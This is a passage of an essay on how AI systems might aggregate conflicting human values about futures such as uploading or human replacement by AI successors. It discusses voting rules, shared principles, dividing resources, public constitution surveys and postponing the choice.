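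Suppose that, with better understanding, 60% of people would mildly favour replacement and 10% would strongly oppose it. The AI might then leave humanity alone, which is what group B wants and group A does not. Humans are already in charge, so an AI that stays out of the dispute benefits the side that wants them to remain so.

Minorities have less protection than this example suggests. Yudkowsky revised his plan while writing it, and decided that a strong enough majority might need the power to rewrite the rules because the programmers' mistakes would otherwise be too hard to correct. He accepted that 80% of humanity might then exclude the other 20%. He was also sure that even a good future would contain things that horrify people today, and suggested, for example, that everyone might be uploaded "whether they like it or not".

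Yudkowsky refused to add a bill of rights, because doing so would impose his own values and he expected to get at least three rights in ten wrong. He did consider a "Last Judge", who would review the predicted outcome and could switch the AI off but not steer it. A Catholic judge and a transhumanist judge would presumably switch it off for different reasons.

Much therefore depends on whether people's wishes would converge. Those who reject AI successors only because they doubt that machines can feel would change their minds if they learned that machines can. But people who value human survival for its own sake have made no factual mistake for the AI to correct. Forethought suggests that reflection could even drive people apart, since those who start with similar views could diverge further the longer they reflect. Even two people who became utilitarians would still have to agree on which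 experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently.

Group A also objects that the AI would consult only the humans alive at the start, who would decide whether to include anyone else. The AI successors who would gain most from replacement would have no say unless those humans gave them one.

### Votes and ratings

AI companies already combine many people's judgments when they train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers, a separate model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to give answers that this model scores highly. When people disagree, the method blends their preferences in a way nobody deliberately chose.

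Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should make this step explicit by using social choice theory, the study of how to combine many preferences into one decision. Several people would rank the same answers, and a voting rule would combine their rankings before training. They expect the result to be fairer, overlook less and be more widely accepted.

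The choice of rule can decide the outcome, as they show with 23 voters and three options. The example below keeps their numbers but uses three of the test futures as the options.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Enhancement | Full automation | Uploading |
| 4 | Enhancement | Uploading | Full automation |
| 9 | Full automation | Uploading | Enhancement |
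| 4 | Uploading | Enhancement | Full automation |
| 2 | Uploading | Full automation | Enhancement |

- The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second. Uploading wins with 25 points, ahead of full automation (24) and enhancement (20).
- Instant runoff removes uploading, which has the fewest first places, and passes its votes to those voters' second choices. Enhancement then beats full automation by 12 to 11.
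- Ranked pairs compares the futures two at a time. Enhancement beats full automation (12 to 11), full automation beats uploading (13 to 10), and uploading beats enhancement (15 to 8). The rule breaks this circle by ignoring the narrowest win, so full automation comes first.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule can avoid every such difficulty. Suppose a rule must turn any set of people's rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking. It must put X above Y if everyone does, and it must compare X with Y using only people's preferences between those two. Only a rule that makes one person a dictator can meet all these conditions. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of the field, describes work showing when alignment methods provably violate such conditions.

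Whoever writes the list of options also has power over the result. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a group in which 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors separately, each gets 26%, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. Similarly, listing "uploads in robot bodies" and "uploads in a virtual world" as separate futures could split the vote for uploading and make it lose under the same rule.

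A more basic flaw for communities with opposite verdicts is that rankings don't show how bad a voter thinks an option is. Nine voters in the table put enhancement last, but they might consider it mildly disappointing or a catastrophe. Ratings would show the difference, but averaging them encourages people to exaggerate. Suppose two people rate an option 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves 3. If the third person reports 0, the average falls from 5 to 4, closer to what they wanted. Using the median, or middle rating, removes this incentive, because it stays at 6 either way. But the median can also be unaffected by sincere horror. If 51 people rate replacement 8 and 49 rate it 0, the median is 8, just as it would be if the 49 had answered 7.

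A chatbot can sometimes avoid choosing between opposing views. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that it could answer a controversial question by listing several typical views. But humanity can't both die out and survive, so a vote on whether it should be replaced has to leave someone with the outcome they dread. Gabriel adds that social choice methods seem unable to settle who should have a vote, which is much of what groups A and B disagree about.

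### Principles that many outlooks can accept

Gabriel treats voting as one of three possible approaches. Another is to look for principles that people already accept for different reasons, as Rawls hoped citizens would. Designers would start from the world's moral and religious traditions and arrive at a short list of shared rules. Gabriel's best candidate is human rights, which thinkers in the African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions have defended.

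Human rights would rule out the worst ways of reaching any of the four futures. An AI that respected them could not kill people to make room for successors, or force anyone to upload. But Shiller's voluntary decline violates nobody's rights. Group B would call the result a catastrophe, but an AI that only enforced rights would have no reason to prevent it. Gabriel notes that rights against harm have wide support, but designers cannot work out from them which goals to pursue. Rights to goods such as healthcare would offer more guidance, but they have less support.

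Agreement on principles can also be shallow. A Catholic and a total utilitarian could both sign a document that promises to respect "dignity" and then disagree about whether an uploaded mind has any. Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents, which found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy but differed on what these words meant and whom they covered. Companies had produced the largest share of the documents, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little representation.

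Gabriel's remaining approach is Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. He thinks they would want AI to be safe and to benefit the worst-off, and tentatively adds that they would want opportunities for human control. This seems to favour group B, but only if everyone behind the veil knows they are human. If they might be digital minds, who could vastly outnumber humans, many would worry more about how humans treat digital minds than about keeping humans in charge. If they might be minds that will exist only if humanity makes room for them, some would choose to have humanity replaced.

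### Dividing the future

If no single set of values suits everyone, each community could have part of the future. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018) that AI could make this attractive by making the world much richer. He calls the result "Paretotopia", after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, because nearly everyone would prefer it to what they have now.

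Drexler's argument assumes that each doubling of someone's wealth adds about the same benefit. Suppose two parties each own half of everything, and the total then grows a thousandfold. If they keep sharing equally, each becomes a thousand times richer, which is about ten doublings. A party that seized everything would become two thousand times richer, but that is only one more doubling, so its benefit would be about 10% larger. If a party would lose all its gains by trying and failing, the attempt is not worth making once the chance of failure exceeds about 9%. He imagines a future in which billionaires build starships and the world's poorest people have only orbital spacecraft.

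Forethought applies the same idea to values. One group could turn the Milky Way into a utopia by ordinary standards, while total utilitarians could fill the other reachable galaxies. Both might get nearly everything they want, as in Shulman and Bostrom's proposed split between humans and super-beneficiaries. Groups could also trade. For example, someone who cares most about recycling might stop littering if a neighbour who hates litter starts to recycle. Some goals can also be achieved in the same place, since people who value bliss and people who value wisdom could create a society that is both blissful and wise.

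Drexler thinks people object to others' wealth and security because those who have them tend to use them at other people's expense. If he is right, good defences would remove the objection. But some people object to what others do even when it can never affect them.

Suppose group H, which wants humans to keep their bodies, holds 90% of all resources, and group U, which wants to upload, holds 10%. H objects to uploads existing anywhere, so its value for the split is

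*V = own share − k × U's share*

where *k* measures how much it minds. An empty universe has a value of 0, and a universe that belongs entirely to H has a value of 1.

- If *k* = 2, *V* = 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.7. H would rather have everything, but it can live with the split.
- If *k* = 10, *V* = 0.9 − 10 × 0.1 = −0.1. H would rather the universe were empty.

If H had expected to control everything, the split becomes an existential catastrophe for H when *k* exceeds 4, assuming that losing half the expected value is enough to count. If the loss has to be 90%, *k* must exceed 8. When *k* exceeds 9, H considers the split worse than extinction, even though H owns nearly everything.

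Giving U a smaller share could make the deal acceptable to H. When *k* is 10, H still prefers the split to an empty universe as long as U holds less than one-eleventh of the resources. Dividing the galaxies is riskier. Suppose H values having the Milky Way at almost 1, and U has nearly everything else. H's total is then about 1 − *k*, so even a *k* of 2 makes the arrangement worse for H than an empty universe.

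Trade might help if U wanted things besides uploads, because H would give up a lot of territory in exchange for fewer of them. But if U values only the number of uploads, it has no use for territory it can't fill with them. A high *k* also gives U more reason to blackmail H by threatening to make more uploads unless H hands over resources. Forethought considers such threats a serious danger to any future built on bargaining, and warns that a majority could ban what a minority values most.

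Nobody has measured *k* for a real community. The Helsinki participants judged another man's decision to upload, so those who condemned him must care at least a little about what others do, but they never had to give anything up to prevent it. A better study would ask people to choose between the 90–10 split and a universe with no uploads in which their own community has a smaller share and the rest stays empty. Someone who finds the split exactly as good as a 70% share without uploads has a *k* of 2, and someone who finds it as good as a 40% share has a *k* of 5. Anyone who would give up their community's entire share to prevent uploads has a *k* of at least 9.

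*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) studied views on AI regulation by showing 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of proposals that differed in several features, then working out from their choices how much each feature mattered. Researchers could use the same method to compare futures, varying how many uploads there are, how far away they live, whether they are happy, and whether they could ever threaten anyone. If *k* falls to nearly zero when the uploads are harmless and far away, Drexler is right about what people fear.

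Everyday disputes suggest that *k* could be high or low. Many Jews and Muslims refuse pork but don't mind others eating it. People who believe abortion is killing usually object to it wherever it happens. Uploading could resemble either case, depending on whether a community thinks it kills the person being uploaded.

Designers might prefer to ignore *k*. Gabriel warns that if an AI automatically counts preferences about other people's conduct, such as disapproval of someone's private sex life, it can restrict those people's freedom. But opposition to slavery in a distant country is also a preference about other people's conduct, and nobody should dismiss it as nosiness. To decide whether H's objection deserves weight, designers would first have to decide whether anything is wrong with uploading, and they hoped to avoid that decision by dividing the future.

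*Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* raises the same problem for the replacement of humanity by AI. Moorhouse contrasts a "humanity forever" view, on which a future run by AI successors might seem to lack what we care about, with Faggella's hope for a worthy successor, and suggests the two sides might trade. People who want humanity to survive somewhere could accept such a deal, but accepting it would be harder for people who think every galaxy under AI control is wasted.

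### What people have asked of today's systems

Developers and researchers have started asking the public what values AI should have, but mostly about chatbots. PRISM, a dataset on what people want from language models, includes survey answers from 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries. For one question, they had to imagine telling a language model how it should always behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed the answers and found that 49% asked for truthfulness, while most other values were each requested by fewer than a quarter.

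People meant different things even by truthfulness. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the AI to share unpopular views. They disagreed openly about how human a chatbot should seem and how strict its safeguards should be. The percentages are approximate, because two people who independently sorted a sample of the answers agreed only moderately. The answers averaged about 40 words, so they probably reflect what came to mind first.

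Anthropic has trained a model to follow a *constitution*, or list of written principles, drawn from the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and the organisers turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution. About half of its ideas matched those in the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias than one trained on the staff's version and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. In 2025 OpenAI also surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave, and changed some of its rules in response.

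The 2023 organisers left statements that divided the participants out of the constitution. For example, some people wanted AI to put the common good above individual liberty and others wanted the reverse, so neither principle was included. This works for a chatbot, which can be polite and accurate without taking sides. If the organisers had asked about replacement, the same procedure would probably have excluded it too, leaving the AI without public guidance on the most important decision.

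People can also agree about a chatbot because they all find it useful. Group A wants a truthful AI to help it design good successors, and group B wants one to warn it about such successors. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people often distinguish between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request. Companies can let users adjust a chatbot's manners and can correct their own mistakes in the next version, but nobody can let each user choose whether humanity survives.

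People can also agree about regulating AI while disagreeing about what it should be used for. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people in all seven countries supported regulation. Overall, they were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety ahead of innovation, although the preference was not statistically significant in China. Transhumanists could vote for safety because an AI disaster could prevent mind uploading, and Catholics because it could destroy God's creation, but they would still disagree about whether to upload anyone once AI was safe.

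### Keeping options open

MacAskill recommends postponing the choice. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he argues that humanity should aim for a "waystation" from which it can still reach many good futures, even if it doesn't yet know which to choose. A society at this waystation would be rich, peaceful and safe from catastrophe, and its people would have time to think about their values. Ord's Long Reflection is one form it could take. MacAskill distrusts detailed utopias because later generations have found most of them repellent.

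The best argument for this policy is that humans who stay in charge can still create successors later, but nobody can bring humans back once they have died out. Yudkowsky gave a similar reason for starting with humanity's combined wishes instead of giving each person their own wish. Humanity could later vote for complete individual freedom, but individuals who each had their own wish could not easily return to a shared decision.

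But while everyone waits, group B gets what it wants, because humans remain in charge. A ban that politicians call temporary could last as long as group B has the votes to renew it. People who reject industrial society would also dispute MacAskill's list of things that are useful for any future, because it includes greater technological capability. Enforcing the wait could require a government strong enough to stop any company or country from acting alone, and that government might never give up its power.

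Waiting would hurt some people who want change more than others. If civilization could last a billion years, a century's delay uses up only a ten-millionth of that time, so a total utilitarian should mind the delay itself very little, as long as the option really stays open. But someone who is dying and hopes to upload can't wait a century. About 60 million people die each year, and those who wanted to live on as uploads would lose their chance for good.

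We also can't assume that waiting protects the right values. Yudkowsky thinks that even most American abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage in the America of 2000. If Americans in 1800 could have blocked such changes until they felt comfortable with them, they would have prevented a great deal of moral progress. Present-day disgust at uploads or AI successors could be a similar mistake, though it could also be a sound warning.

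These objections count more against an indefinite ban than against waiting. Governments could set a date for reconsidering the ban and require a new majority to extend it, so that group B would have to keep persuading people. They could also pay for research into whether AIs are conscious, which might change minds on both sides. And they could delay only the steps that would prevent other people from having the future they want. One dying volunteer who uploads takes nothing from anyone else, but an upload who makes a billion copies with voting rights could soon outvote everyone who stayed human. A community with a high *k* would still object to the volunteer's upload, and a government that allowed it would have to overrule that community.
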